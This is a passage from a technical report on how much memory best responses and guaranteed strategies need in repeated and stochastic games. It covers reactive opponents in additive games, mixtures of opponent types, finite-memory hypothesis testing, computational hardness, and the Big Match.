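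Chen and colleagues describe these methods as efficient because they measure the running time against the size of the input, a table of n²ᴷ entries that lists the opponent's response to every K-round history. When the opponent has a shorter description, the same method can be very wasteful, and building the MDP from the smallest machine that plays the opponent's strategy is often better. An opponent that copies the player's move from ten rounds ago needs a machine with 1,024 states, about a thousandth of the number of ten-round histories. Rubinstein's strategy of punishing a defection for three rounds needs only four states, compared with 64 three-round histories.

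## When a player can remember less than the opponent

A player never needs more than K rounds of memory against an opponent who remembers K rounds, and against some opponents fewer rounds work just as well. In 2025, Lesigang and colleagues proved that K − 1 rounds are enough if the game is additive and the opponent looks only at the player's moves.

Reactive and self-reactive strategies can depend on more than one past round. A reactive-n strategy uses the other player's last n actions. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, is a reactive-2 strategy that defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. A self-reactive-n strategy uses the player's own last n actions, so a pure one produces the same sequence of moves against every opponent. In an additive game, a player's payoff is the sum of f(i), which depends on the player's own action i, and g(j), which depends on the opponent's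 action j. In the donation game, f = −1 and g = 3 for cooperation, and both are 0 for defection.

By the theorem, every reactive-n strategy in an additive game with long-run average payoffs has a pure best response that is self-reactive-(n − 1). A pure strategy that remembers only its own last move must settle into alternation, constant cooperation or constant defection. Against the two-round opponent of LaPorte and colleagues, these average 2.05, 2 and 0 respectively. Alternation is therefore a best response among all strategies, although it requires only half the opponent's memory.

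### Splitting a loop in two

The proof starts from a pure self-reactive-n best response. One always exists because the opponent remembers only the player's last n moves. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) proves this directly for games with two actions, and *Best Responses in Repeated Games with Conditional Strategies* (Lesigang, 2025) extends it to any finite number of actions. The player's last n moves determine the next move, and only finitely many sequences of n moves are possible. Play therefore ends in a loop, and the long-run payoff is the average over that loop.

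The player needs to remember the nth move only if the loop contains two n-move histories that differ only in their oldest move but lead to different next moves. Swapping those two next moves splits the loop into two shorter ones. Together, the new loops contain the same histories as the original, so the opponent's responses are the same and the player takes each action as often as before. In an additive game, nothing else affects the payoff. The original loop's average payoff is therefore the average of the two new loops' payoffs, weighted by their lengths, so at least one new loop does as well as the original. If the player still needs the oldest move to follow that loop, the player can split it again. Each split shortens the loop, so the player eventually reaches one that requires remembering only n − 1 moves.

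Lesigang illustrates this with a reactive-3 opponent in the donation game. The table lists the player's last three moves, oldest first, using C for cooperation and D for defection. The opponent defects after any history not in the table.

| Player's last three moves | Probability that the opponent cooperates | Player's next move | Next move after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 0.1 | D | C |
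| CCD | 0.2 | C | C |
| CDC | 0.3 | C | C |
| DCC | 0.4 | C | D |

The player's original loop is CCCD. Over four rounds, the player gains 3 because the opponent cooperates once on average, and loses 3 by cooperating three times, so the average payoff is 0. The player defects after CCC but cooperates after DCC, so two moves of memory are not enough. If the player swaps these two moves, the loop splits into two. One is constant cooperation, which averages 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the other repeats CCD, which averages (2.7 − 2)/3, or about 0.23. With weights of 1/4 and 3/4, these average to the original 0. The player can follow the better loop, CCD, with two moves of memory by defecting after two cooperations and cooperating otherwise.

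The theorem makes it much easier to search for best responses and test for equilibrium. A pure self-reactive-3 strategy in a two-action game specifies a move for each of eight histories, which gives 2⁸ = 256 candidate replies to a reactive-3 opponent. With two moves of memory there are four histories and only 2⁴ = 16 candidates. Many candidates end in the same loop, so even fewer comparisons are needed. Lesigang counts 19 possible loops with three moves of memory and six with two, namely C, D, CD, CCD, CDD and CCDD. Against the opponent in the table, CCD has the highest average of the six, so no strategy of any length does better. The saving grows quickly with memory, since there are 30,176 loops with five moves of memory but only 179 with four.

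Before the theorem, Glynatsi and colleagues had already found that a few checks are enough to identify partner strategies, which never defect first and are in equilibrium with themselves. In the donation game, a reactive-2 strategy that never defects first needs to be checked only against constant defection and alternation. A reactive-3 strategy needs to be checked against the five loops above other than constant cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a reactive-2 partner must always cooperate if the other player cooperated in both of the last two rounds. If the other player cooperated in only one of them, the partner's probability of cooperating, averaged over the two possible orders, must be at most 5/6. If the other player cooperated in neither, it must be at most 2/3. The opponent in LaPorte and colleagues' work cooperates with probability 0.85 after a single cooperation, slightly above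 the 5/6 limit, so alternation earns more against it than mutual cooperation does.

### Why the game must be additive

Lesigang and colleagues assume long-run average payoffs, but the Bellman equation gives the same result for discounted ones, and shows more directly why the oldest move is irrelevant. Let x be the player's oldest remembered move and h the n − 1 moves since. The value of this history against a reactive-n opponent is

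v(x, h) = (1 − δ) G(x, h) + max over a of [(1 − δ) f(a) + δ v(h, a)],

where G(x, h) is the expected value of g for the opponent's current move. The player's past moves have already fixed the odds of that move, and in an additive game it is worth the same whatever the player does now. The player's choice of a affects only the terms in square brackets, which do not contain x.

Tit-for-tat is the case n = 1, so in the donation game some constant action should be a best response to it. Against tit-for-tat, each cooperation costs the player 1 now and brings 3 in the next round, which is worth 3δ now. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile in every round if δ is above 1/3, and in no round if δ is below 1/3. The payoffs confirm this. Constant cooperation is worth 2, constant defection is worth 3(1 − δ), and alternation starting with defection is worth

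(1 − δ)(3 − δ + 3δ² − δ³ + …) = (3 − δ)/(1 + δ).

| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Alternate, starting with defection | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.60 |

Alternation's payoff lies between those of the other two strategies, except at δ = 1/3, where all three are equal. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, alternation is the best response when δ is between 1/4 and 2/3, because defecting in that game gains more when tit-for-tat is cooperating than when it is defecting.

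The theorem can also fail for long-run averages if the game is not additive. Suppose an opponent in the standard prisoner's dilemma always cooperates after the player cooperates, and cooperates half the time after the player defects. Constant cooperation and constant defection both average 3. Alternation averages 3.25, because the player earns 5 in the rounds when they defect and an average of 1.5 in the others. Randomising with the same odds in every round earns at most 3.125, so the best response requires as much memory as the opponent has. In the donation game, constant cooperation against the same opponent averages 2, constant defection averages 1.5, and alternation averages 1.75, halfway between the two.

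### Why the opponent must be reactive

Lesigang and colleagues note that the theorem does not extend to general memory-n opponents, who may also take their own moves into account. One counterexample is a one-memory opponent in the donation game that cooperates only if, in the previous round, it defected and the player cooperated. The player does best by cooperating when the opponent is about to defect and defecting when it is about to cooperate. The player's payoffs then alternate between −1 and 3, for an average of 1. A player without memory averages 0.5 by always cooperating, 0 by always defecting, and at most 0.54 by cooperating with a fixed probability.

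Because the game is still additive, the player gives up the same payoff by cooperating whatever the opponent's current move is. But the gain from cooperating depends on that move, because this opponent rewards cooperation only if it defected in the same round. To predict the move, the player needs to remember everything the opponent remembers, including the oldest round. A reactive opponent ignores its own moves, so the player doesn't need to predict them.

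### All the symmetric equilibria of one-round reactive strategies

In 2026, Lesigang and colleagues used these results to find every symmetric Nash equilibrium in reactive-1 strategies, for additive games with any finite number of actions and long-run average payoffs. Let V(a) be the average payoff from always playing action a against a given reactive strategy. Then

V(a) = f(a) + Σ p(j | a) g(j), summed over all j,

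where p(j | a) is the probability that the strategy responds to a with j. A player who varies its actions earns the average of these values, weighted by how often it plays each action. The same is true of a strategy that plays against a copy of itself. It is therefore a best response to itself exactly when every action it keeps playing against the copy has the highest V.

Each equilibrium thus corresponds to a set S of actions, those that the strategy plays against itself in the long run. Lesigang and colleagues call it an S-supporting equilibrium and prove that four conditions are necessary and sufficient:

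- After any action in S, the strategy responds only with actions in S.
- If long-run play depends on the opening moves, the opening moves lead to play within S.
- V is the same for every action in S.
- V is no higher for any action outside S.

If several sets meet the conditions, S is the smallest. All the conditions except the one on opening moves are linear equations and inequalities in the response probabilities. One can check them without calculating how often each pair of actions occurs when the strategy is played against itself, which is usually the hard part of testing for equilibrium.

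In the donation game, suppose a player cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and with probability q after the opponent defects. Then V is 3p − 1 for cooperation and 3q for defection, so there are three kinds of equilibrium.

| Actions in S | Conditions | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | p = 1 and q ≤ 2/3 | 2 |
| Defection | q = 0 and p ≤ 1/3 | 0 |
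| Both | p − q = 1/3 and 0 < q < 2/3 | 3q |

Tit-for-tat, with p = 1 and q = 0, is a cooperative equilibrium if it opens with cooperation. When S contains every action, as in the last row, the strategy is an equalizer, so every opponent gets the same average payoff against it. An equalizer with p = 2/3 and q = 1/3 gives every opponent an average of 1. Cooperating lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 in the current round and raises the probability of receiving 3 in the next round from 1/3 to 2/3, so the opponent neither gains nor loses on average. Every strategy is therefore a best response to an equalizer, including the equalizer itself.

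Generous tit-for-tat, with p = 1 and q = 2/3, also gives every opponent the same payoff, in this case 2. It belongs in the first row because two players who use it always cooperate with each other. Glynatsi and colleagues show that when players sometimes make mistakes, it is the only reactive-1 equalizer that can sustain cooperation in equilibrium.

The conditions also cover games with more actions. Suppose the donation game has a third action, punishment, that lowers both players' payoffs. No equilibrium can consist of punishment alone, because a player who defected instead would avoid the loss from punishing, and the opponent could do nothing worse in response than keep punishing. But adding this action makes the conditions for cooperative equilibria easier to meet.

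### Which equilibria last in a simulated population

Lesigang and colleagues also simulated a donation game with a third, moderate action, which costs 0.5 and gives the other player 2. Full cooperation costs 1, and they varied its benefit from 2.2 to 4. All 100 members of the population used the same strategy except when a mutant appeared. In each of 100 million steps, a mutant with a random reactive-1 strategy either took over the population or died out, and strategies that earned more were more likely to take over. Random strategies almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so the researchers counted strategies that nearly met the conditions.

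Of the seven possible sets S, only two were common. Equilibria with moderation alone were the most frequent when full cooperation had a small benefit, and equilibria with full cooperation alone replaced them as the benefit rose. To find out why, the researchers tested how well 100 exact equilibria of each kind resisted replacement by random mutants, using 100,000 mutants per equilibrium. At a benefit of 3, the moderate equilibria were the most resistant. At 3.5, the moderate and fully cooperative equilibria were about equally resistant, yet the cooperative ones were much more common in the population.

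The remaining difference comes from how easily random mutation produces each kind. At a benefit of 3, if a strategy always responds to full cooperation with full cooperation and its other responses are drawn uniformly at random, it has about a 61 per cent chance of satisfying the remaining equilibrium conditions. The chance is 34 per cent for moderation and 0.7 per cent for defection, which helps explain why equilibria of constant defection hardly appeared.

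Equalizers and the equilibria with a single action both have four free parameters, out of the six that describe a reactive-1 strategy in this game. But mutants replaced equalizers more often than any other kind of equilibrium. This is probably because a mutant earns at least as much against equalizers as equalizers earn against each other, so mutants that do well among themselves can spread.

These frequencies depend on the uniform draw of mutants. LaPorte and colleagues point out that how mutants arise affects the outcome of such simulations even when longer memory cannot produce new payoffs against the resident strategy. That is the case here, since any finite-memory mutant has the same payoffs against a reactive-1 resident as a strategy that ignores the past and plays each action as often as the mutant does.

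## Opponents of unknown type: when the best response needs unlimited memory

K rounds of memory are enough against a K-memory opponent only if the player knows the opponent's strategy. Often a player knows only what the strategy might be, as in a tournament where the next rival could be any of the other entrants. Suppose the opponent uses a mixed strategy, drawing one of several simple strategies, or types, before play begins. The player knows the possible types and their probabilities, but not which type was drawn. Evidence from the distant past can then matter as much as evidence from the last round.

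Matching pennies is the guessing game from earlier, except that the player loses 1 for a wrong guess. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be "always heads" or "always tails", one round of memory is enough, since the player can copy the opponent's last move. If the two types are instead biased coins, one showing heads with probability 0.6 in every round and the other with probability 0.4, no finite memory is enough for a best response, even though both types are still stationary.

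### Beliefs about the type

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a one-player problem in which the player sees only part of the state. Zhu and Lin prove that answering a mixture of K-memory strategies is a problem of this kind. Its state consists of the window H, the current state S of the game and the opponent's type i, and the player sees only H and S. The player can, however, keep a belief b, which gives the probability of each type in light of play so far. When the opponent takes action a, Bayes' rule changes the belief to

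b′(i) = b(i) πᵢ(a | H, S) / Σ b(j) πⱼ(a | H, S), summed over all types j,

where πᵢ is the strategy of type i. Nothing else about the past is relevant, so the player faces an MDP whose state is b, H and S together. The best response is again a pure rule with one action for each state, but there may be infinitely many beliefs and hence infinitely many states.

The difficulty arises because the opponent's type stays fixed. If the opponent redrew its type every round, independently of past moves, earlier play would not help predict the current type, and Zhu and Lin point out that a constant-memory reply would be optimal.

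If none of the types randomises, a finite machine can play the best response, though it may need to be much larger than any of the types. A deterministic type either makes the move the player has just seen or does not, so each observation can rule types out but leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. The player therefore needs to track only which types remain possible and what state each is in, which for k automata with n states each gives at most (n + 1)ᵏ combinations.

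Sometimes the player has to risk a lower payoff to learn the opponent's type. Take the standard prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9 and an opponent that either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. A player who always cooperates gets 3 and never learns which type the opponent is. The player can instead test the opponent by defecting in round 1 and cooperating in round 2. If the opponent cooperates in round 2, the player defects from then on, and otherwise the player keeps cooperating. Compared with constant cooperation, this gains 1.82 against the unconditional cooperator and loses 0.07 against tit-for-tat, so the test is worthwhile if the probability of an unconditional cooperator is above about 4 per cent. If the other possible type is grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, a single defection ends cooperation for good, and the player should defect only if that probability is above 44 per cent.

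### Following the majority

In matching pennies, the opponent shows its move in every round and ignores the player's, so the player learns the same amount whatever it guesses. It can therefore make the best guess for the current round. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 type by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If heads lead by d, the odds are 1.5ᵈ to 1. Guessing heads has an expected payoff of 0.2(2b − 1), where b is the probability of the 0.6 type, so the player should guess heads when heads lead, tails when tails lead, and either when they are tied.

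No finite automaton can follow this rule. Suppose one with m states could, and consider its state after runs of 0, 2, 4, … and 2m heads. Two of these m + 1 runs, of lengths i < j, must leave it in the same state. If i + 1 tails then follow each run, tails lead by one after the shorter run, while heads still lead after the longer one because j is at least i + 2. The automaton is again in the same state in both cases, so it makes the same guess, which is wrong in one of them. Both histories occur with positive probability, so with discounted payoffs the automaton is not a best response.

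Randomising does not help. After each run of heads, a machine with random transitions could be in any of a certain set of states. There are finitely many such sets, so two runs of different lengths must again lead to the same set. After the same tails are added to both runs, the machine would have to guess heads with certainty in one case and tails with certainty in the other, which is impossible from the same set of states. The argument also applies to K-memory strategies, since a finite machine can carry out any of them.

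A mixture of stationary strategies is equivalent to its average only against stationary replies. Zhu and Lin claim the equivalence without this restriction, and this example is a stronger counterexample to their claim than the single coin toss. Here the average is a fair coin, against which every reply earns 0, but following the majority earns up to 0.2 against the mixture. The best response can need unlimited memory even when the game has a single state and the opponent is one of two memoryless types.

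The best response here is still very easy to compute, since it only compares two counts. Some mixtures of randomising types require no memory at all. For example, if an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with either probability 0.9 in each round or probability 0.1 in each round, always defecting is the best response to both types.

### How much a finite memory loses

The proof shows that a finite machine makes mistakes, but not how costly they are. By the law of large numbers, a player who counts without limit eventually follows the right side in almost every round, for a long-run average of 0.2. Progress is slow, with an expected payoff of 0 in round 1, 0.04 in round 2 and about 0.19 after 100 rounds. If a player with less memory is on the wrong side in a fraction e of rounds, the average is

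0.2(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.2(1 − 2e).

The player can use a counter with m states in a row, where m is even. The counter moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, and stays put when it would run off either end. The player guesses heads in the upper half and tails in the lower half. Against the 0.6 type, the counter spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the one below it, so the share of time it spends in the lower half is e = 1/(1 + 1.5^(m/2)). With two states, the player copies the opponent's last move and averages 0.04.

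A player who follows the majority of the opponent's last nine moves needs a machine with 512 states to store them in order, is on the wrong side 27 per cent of the time, and averages 0.093. A counter with ten states does better, averaging 0.153.

The best possible machine does better than the counter. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied a machine that observes independent draws from one of two known distributions and has to say which. For equally likely distributions, they proved that the long-run error of a machine with m states is at least

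1/(1 + γ^((m − 1)/2)).

Here γ is the largest likelihood ratio an observation can have divided by the smallest, and it measures how sharply single observations can distinguish the two distributions. For the two coins, the largest and smallest ratios are 1.5 and 1/1.5, so γ = 2.25 and the bound is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m − 1)). The table converts both error rates into payoffs in matching pennies.

| Number of states | Average payoff of the counter | Upper limit for any machine |
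|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.190 |
| 20 | 0.193 | 0.1998 |
| Unlimited | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, identifies the main idea of the proof, which is to order the machine's states by a ratio. A state's ratio is the share of time the machine spends there against the 0.6 type, divided by the share it spends there against the 0.4 type. If the ordered list is cut in two at any point, then in the long run the machine crosses the cut equally often in each direction, whichever type it faces. From any given state, the probability of a particular crossing differs between the two types by a factor of at most 1.5, so the ratios of the two states next to the cut differ by a factor of at most 1.5² = 2.25. The highest of the m ratios is therefore at most 2.25^(m − 1) times the lowest. A machine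 with error e against both types needs the highest ratio to be at least ((1 − e)/e)² times the lowest, so 2.25^(m − 1) must be at least ((1 − e)/e)², which gives the bound.

The counter falls short because it spends too much time in the middle, where the evidence is weak. Hellman and Cover's remedy, which *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes in detail, is to make the end states hard to leave. When a toss contradicts an end state, the machine moves inwards only with some small probability. As that probability shrinks, the machine spends almost all its time at one end or the other, and the odds in favour of the correct end approach 1.5^(m − 1). A ten-state machine can then come as close as one likes to the performance of an 18-state counter, though in general no machine reaches the bound exactly. The drawback is that a machine at the wrong end may stay there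 for a very long time, which does not affect the long-run average payoff but can greatly reduce a discounted one.

Randomisation, which a player never needs against a known opponent, is therefore useful when memory is too short for the problem. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any number of states m, there are problems in which every deterministic machine with m states does little better than guess, while a two-state machine that randomises is almost always right. For a given problem, however, the memory saved is limited. According to *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972), some fixed number of extra bits is enough for a deterministic machine to beat the best randomising one, however large the two machines are. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, so this multiplies the number of states by a constant.

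### What a free clock changes

Some authors let a limited-memory strategy depend on the date. When payoffs are long-run averages, this reverses the result for matching pennies. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, report that Thomas Cover found a four-state rule that uses a clock and has an error that tends to zero.

One such rule changes its guess only after a rare event, a whole block of identical tosses. The clock divides play into blocks of slowly growing length, which test alternately for heads and for tails. One bit of memory holds the current guess, and another records whether every toss in the current block has come up on the side being tested. If every toss has, that side becomes the guess. Let the nth test for each side last about 1.5 ln n rounds. Against the 0.6 type, the nth test for heads then succeeds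 with probability roughly n^(−0.77), and the nth test for tails with probability roughly n^(−1.37). Summed over n, the first probabilities diverge and the second converge, so with probability 1 tests for heads succeed infinitely often and tests for tails only finitely many times. From some round on, the player always guesses heads, and the long-run average is 0.2.

Later work reduced the number of states to three. Berg and colleagues call such results absurd and prefer to exclude free clocks, because a clock is itself a form of memory, and counting to n takes about log₂ n bits. When payoffs are discounted, finite memory is not enough even with a clock. After n rounds, the lead of heads over tails can take n + 1 values, and for any two of them some sequence of further tosses would put heads ahead in one case and tails in the other. An exact best response must therefore distinguish all n +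 1 values, so the number of states it needs grows with the number of rounds played.

### Using one's own moves as a record

A player with a very short window can store evidence about the opponent's type in its own moves. Wang and Lin (2019) give an example in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, though they do not describe it this way. (The "mixed" strategies in their title are behavioural strategies in this report's terms.) In a tournament of the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player meets nine opponents of one type and one of another, and must use the same strategy against all ten. Its average score equals its expected payoff against one opponent drawn at random from the ten. The table gives each side's probability of cooperating after each result of the previous round, with a randomised strategy for the player in the last column.

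| Previous round | Common type | Rare type | Player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Only the player cooperated | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both defected | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The best response to the common type is to always cooperate, which averages 2, and the best response to the rare type is to always defect, which averages 4. A player who could tell the types apart would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. Wang and Lin find that tit-for-tat is the best pure one-memory strategy, averaging 1.90. The randomised strategy in the table averages 2.02.

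This strategy repeats its own last move, except that after the opponent defects it switches one time in ten. The rare type often defects against a cooperator and seldom against a defector, so the player tends towards defection against that type and towards cooperation against the common one. It cooperates in about 70 per cent of rounds against the common type and 27 per cent against the rare one. Its last move works like a two-state version of Hellman and Cover's machine. If it switched one time in a hundred instead, the average would rise slightly, to 2.03.

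Wang and Lin conclude that a tournament may have no pure best response, but their example establishes this only for players limited to one round of memory. A player with unlimited memory can update its belief after every round and play the best response to the more likely type. This pure strategy averages 2.2, because the opponent's moves keep revealing its type whatever the player does.

### Finding the best response

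Computing a best response to a single known automaton is easy. In 1988 Itzhak Gilboa showed that it stays easy against any fixed number of opponents who each use an automaton, but becomes hard if the number of opponents can grow. Two years later Elchanan Ben-Porath proved a similar result for one opponent whose automaton is drawn at random. In that case, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds a best-response automaton in polynomial time.

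Finding a best response can be computationally hard when there are many types of opponent. Suppose we have a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true or x₃ is false", involving n variables, and each clause corresponds to one type. The automaton for a clause reads the player's first n moves as settings of the variables and records whether they satisfy the clause, which takes about 2n states. The player's payoff in every later round is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. All the types behave identically in the first n rounds, so the player can't learn which type it faces before making those moves. If the types are equally likely, the player's expected long-run payoff is the share of clauses that its first n moves satisfy. A best response must therefore satisfy as many clauses as possible, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm. When the number of types is fixed, this difficulty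 disappears because the (n + 1)ᵏ combinations counted earlier grow only polynomially with n.

These types are deterministic, so an algorithm can always find the best response eventually. For types that randomise, Zhu and Lin raise the possibility that no algorithm can. They prove that the problem is equivalent to another one and make a conjecture about how hard that other problem is.

The best-response problem is equivalent to solving a contextual MDP, in which chance selects one of several MDPs, the context, before play begins. The player sees the current state but not the context, which never changes. The best-response problem is easy to convert into this form, with the opponent's type as the context and each pair of window and game state as a state.

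For the opposite direction, Zhu and Lin build a stochastic game in which each of the opponent's stationary types corresponds to a context. In their simplest construction, the opponent has one action for each context, and each type always plays the action for its context. But players in their model see each other's actions, so the first round would reveal the context, and the game would be easier than the contextual MDP it is meant to represent. The proof also matches only the probabilities of the next state and omits rewards that depend on the context.

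Splitting each round in two repairs the argument, at least for contextual MDPs in which the player sees its rewards. In the first half, the player acts and the game records the action in its state. In the second half, the opponent chooses the next state and the player's reward with the probabilities set by its context. The discount factor for each half is √δ. The opponent's action now reveals only what the player would have seen anyway, and each type is still stationary. With this change, the two problems are equally hard.

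According to Zhu and Lin, it is commonly believed that contextual MDPs are not significantly easier than POMDPs in general, but they do not prove this. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that solving infinite-horizon POMDPs optimally is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If contextual MDPs are as hard, no algorithm can find the best response to every mixture of constant-memory strategies. Zhu and Lin write only that the best response is "possibly even not computable".

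Even if the conjecture is true, a player who discounts can always compute a nearly optimal response, so undecidability could affect only exactly optimal play. In matching pennies with δ = 0.9, everything after round 50 can change the total payoff by only about 0.01. An algorithm could compare every plan for the first 50 rounds and choose the best. The same method works for any discount factor and any margin of error, though the number of plans may be enormous.

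Contextual MDPs also appear to be easier than POMDPs for some other goals. Computer scientists who study verification call almost the same model a multiple-environment MDP. They usually give the player a parity objective. Each state has a number, and the player wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) assume that the player faces the worst of the possible environments. They give one algorithm that approximates the best achievable probability of winning and another that decides whether this probability is 1. The second runs in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed. Both problems are undecidable for general POMDPs.

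*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) extends the approximation to an environment drawn at random with known odds, which corresponds to a mixed opponent. The algorithm relies on the environment never changing. Each time the player takes an action whose results have different odds in two environments, the outcome is evidence about which is the true one. After enough of these observations, the probability the player assigns to at least one environment is very likely to be close to zero. The algorithm then discards that environment, which changes the probability of winning by at most the probability assigned to it. Repeating this eventually leaves a single environment, which is an ordinary MDP.

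In a general POMDP the hidden state keeps changing, so a player who has worked it out can lose track of it again. If the environment is fixed, a player who is certain stays certain, and observations never increase uncertainty on average, although a single observation can. In an example from Bordais and Raskin, a deck holds two copies of one card and one of another, and the player thinks with probability 3/4 that card 2 is the duplicate. Drawing card 2 raises this probability to 6/7, while drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5, making the player less certain.

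These results count against the conjecture as a general claim about contextual MDPs, because they give algorithms for problems that no algorithm can solve for POMDPs. They do not refute it for the discounted payoffs that Zhu and Lin consider, because those depend mostly on the early rounds, while a parity objective depends only on what happens infinitely often.

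## Opponents without a memory limit: guaranteed payoffs and replies that cannot be computed

If the opponent may use any strategy, a player can need growing memory for two further reasons. The player may want to guarantee a payoff whatever the opponent does, or may know the opponent's strategy, but that strategy is a complicated program.

Unlike a best response, which is chosen for one particular opponent, a strategy that guarantees a payoff must secure it against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy and picks the most damaging reply. A player needs no memory to do this in an ordinary repeated game. In matching pennies, tossing a fair coin in every round guarantees an average of 0, and in other games the player can repeat the safest randomised action of the stage game. In stochastic games, the memory needed depends on how the player values future payoffs.

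### Discounted games need no memory

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Its value is the payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can stop player 1 from exceeding. Shapley showed in 1953 that the values of the states in a discounted zero-sum stochastic game satisfy

v(S) = val [(1 − δ) u(S, a, b) + δ Σ T(S′ | S, a, b) v(S′)], with the sum over all next states S′.

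Here "val" is the value of the one-round game whose payoffs are in the brackets. This is the Bellman equation with "val" in place of the maximum, and Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, notes that the same contraction argument shows it has exactly one solution. Player 1 has a stationary strategy of using an optimal randomised action of the one-round game in each state. It guarantees v(S) against opponents with any amount of memory, because the bound holds in every round regardless of past play. If the game has a known last round, the player also needs to know how many rounds are left, but still nothing about past play.

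### The Big Match

In 1957, Gillette used a game called the Big Match to show how different long-run averages are. In each round, player 2 moves left or right while player 1 decides whether to continue or stop. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1's move | Player 2 moves left | Player 2 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |
| Stop | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |

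Player 1 wants to stop in a round when player 2 moves left, and to continue when player 2 moves right. Player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round to choose between left and right.

With discounting, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by stopping with probability p = (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) in every round. If the game continues, the later rounds are worth 1/2, so player 1 expects p + (1 − p)δ/2 against left and (1 − p)(1 − δ/2) against right. Both equal 1/2 at this p, which is 1/11 when δ = 0.9 and 1/101 when δ = 0.99. For a game of known length, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman give the corresponding rule in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, which is to stop with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds remain.

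When payoffs are long-run averages, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 never stops, player 2 always moves left and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 stops with any fixed positive probability, player 2 always moves right. The game then stops at some point with probability 1, and player 1 gets 0 from then on.

Knowing the round number does not help player 1. Suppose player 1 fixes in advance a probability of stopping for each round. For any small ε, there is a round N such that the chance that player 1 stops after round N is below ε. Player 2 can move right until round N and left in every later round. Player 1 then gets 1 if it stops after round N and 0 otherwise, so its expected long-run average is below ε.

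A finite automaton fails too, even one that randomises. Player 2 moves left with a small probability ε in each round for a very long time, and then moves left for ever. If the automaton stops during the first stretch, player 1's expected payoff is only ε. If it has not stopped by the end of that stretch, it is almost certainly in a state from which it can never stop, because from any other state it would have had at least a fixed chance of stopping every few rounds. Player 2 can then move left for ever at no risk. This also rules out windows of any fixed length.

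The opponent and the rules are the same as in the discounted game, so these failures come from the payoff criterion. They also depend on player 2's freedom to change its behaviour. According to *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), player 1 can secure 1/2 against any stationary opponent by tossing a coin once, before play, to decide between stopping immediately and continuing for ever. If the opponent moves right with probability q, stopping immediately is worth 1 − q and continuing for ever is worth q, so the average is 1/2.

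### Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy

In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that uses past moves to guarantee player 1 almost 1/2. Strategies that ignore past moves guarantee nothing. The past matters even though the game ahead is the same in every round until somebody stops. Hansen and colleagues call dismissing past moves for this reason an erroneous use of the principle of sunk cost.

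Player 1 keeps track of m, the number of times player 2 has moved right minus the number of times it has moved left. Player 1 also chooses a whole number M in advance, and in each round stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

Player 1 has been earning well and rarely stops when player 2 has often moved right. If player 2 has often moved left, player 1 has earned little but is more likely to stop, which player 2 should fear after moving left. Player 1 stops for certain if m falls to −M.

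Renault proves that this strategy guarantees an expected average over the first T rounds of at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

The proof gives player 1 a score of 1/2 while the game continues, 1 once player 1 has stopped against left, and 0 once it has stopped against right. Let w(M) = M/(2(M + 1)), and let p = 1/(M + 1)² be the chance of stopping in round 1. If player 2 moves left and the game continues, m falls by 1, and player 1 plays on as if it had started with M − 1. If player 2 moves right, player 1 plays on as if it had started with M + 1. The formula for p makes both moves equally good for player 2:

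p + (1 − p) w(M − 1) = (1 − p) w(M + 1) = w(M).

By induction, the expected score never falls below w(M). Before stopping, player 1 can actually earn at most M/2 less in total than 1/2 per round, because player 2's left moves can never outnumber their right moves by more than M. Dividing this shortfall by T gives the second term of the guarantee.

| M | Chance of stopping in round 1 | Guarantee over 100 rounds | Guarantee over 10,000 rounds | Long-run guarantee |
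|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.245 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 1/100 | 0.405 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 99 | 1/10,000 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.495 |

A larger M raises the guaranteed long-run payoff, but player 1 takes longer to reach it. Player 1 can guarantee a payoff as close to 1/2 as it likes, though no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2.

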